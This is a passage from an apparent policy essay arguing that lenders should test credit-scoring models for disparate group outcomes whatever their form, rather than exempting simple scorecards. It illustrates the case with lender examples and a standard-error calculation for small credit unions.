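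A uniform rule already takes less work to follow with a simple model. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires the same kind of explanation from everyone, and a lender with a scorecard can produce it in a minute, so it benefits from the model's simplicity without an exemption. An exemption would only remove work that the lender must do even with a simple model, such as measuring approval rates by group.

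An alternative rule, based on use and measured outcomes, would require every lender that uses a score for consumer loans to measure approvals and defaults by group, and to investigate large gaps whatever the model's form. (Colorado's draft test for life insurers includes a similar check of outcomes.) Earnest would have had to measure the effect of its college subscore, which it could have skipped under an exemption for readable models. Upstart would have faced the same tests as Earnest, rather than much stricter ones imposed because its model was unfamiliar.

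The Federal Reserve's scorecards would also have prompted an investigation, because their adverse impact ratio for black people was 0.27 at the middle cut-off. The investigators would have found little or no proxy effect for race. An outcome rule would therefore make some lenders pay for investigations that find no proxy, but those lenders would still learn how large the disparity is and could look for a less discriminatory model.

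An outcome rule works worst for small lenders. Suppose a credit union approves 60 percent of its 20 applicants from one group and 75 percent of its 200 other applicants. The gap is 15 percentage points, but its standard error is 11 points, so it could easily be chance. Reading the scorecard for suspicious rows may be the best check available to this lender. If 50 similar lenders bought the same scorecard and pooled their records, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points. A supervisor or the scorecard's vendor could pool the records, and the lenders would only need to supply them.

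Regulators could reasonably require less of the validation that a simple form makes easier. A lender whose scorecard has no interactions between inputs doesn't need to search for them, and a lender that refits the same scorecard to the same records doesn't need to check whether randomness in the fitting has changed the weights. But a model's effect on different groups depends on who applies and where management sets the cut-off, so lenders should test for it as often with a scorecard as with a neural network.
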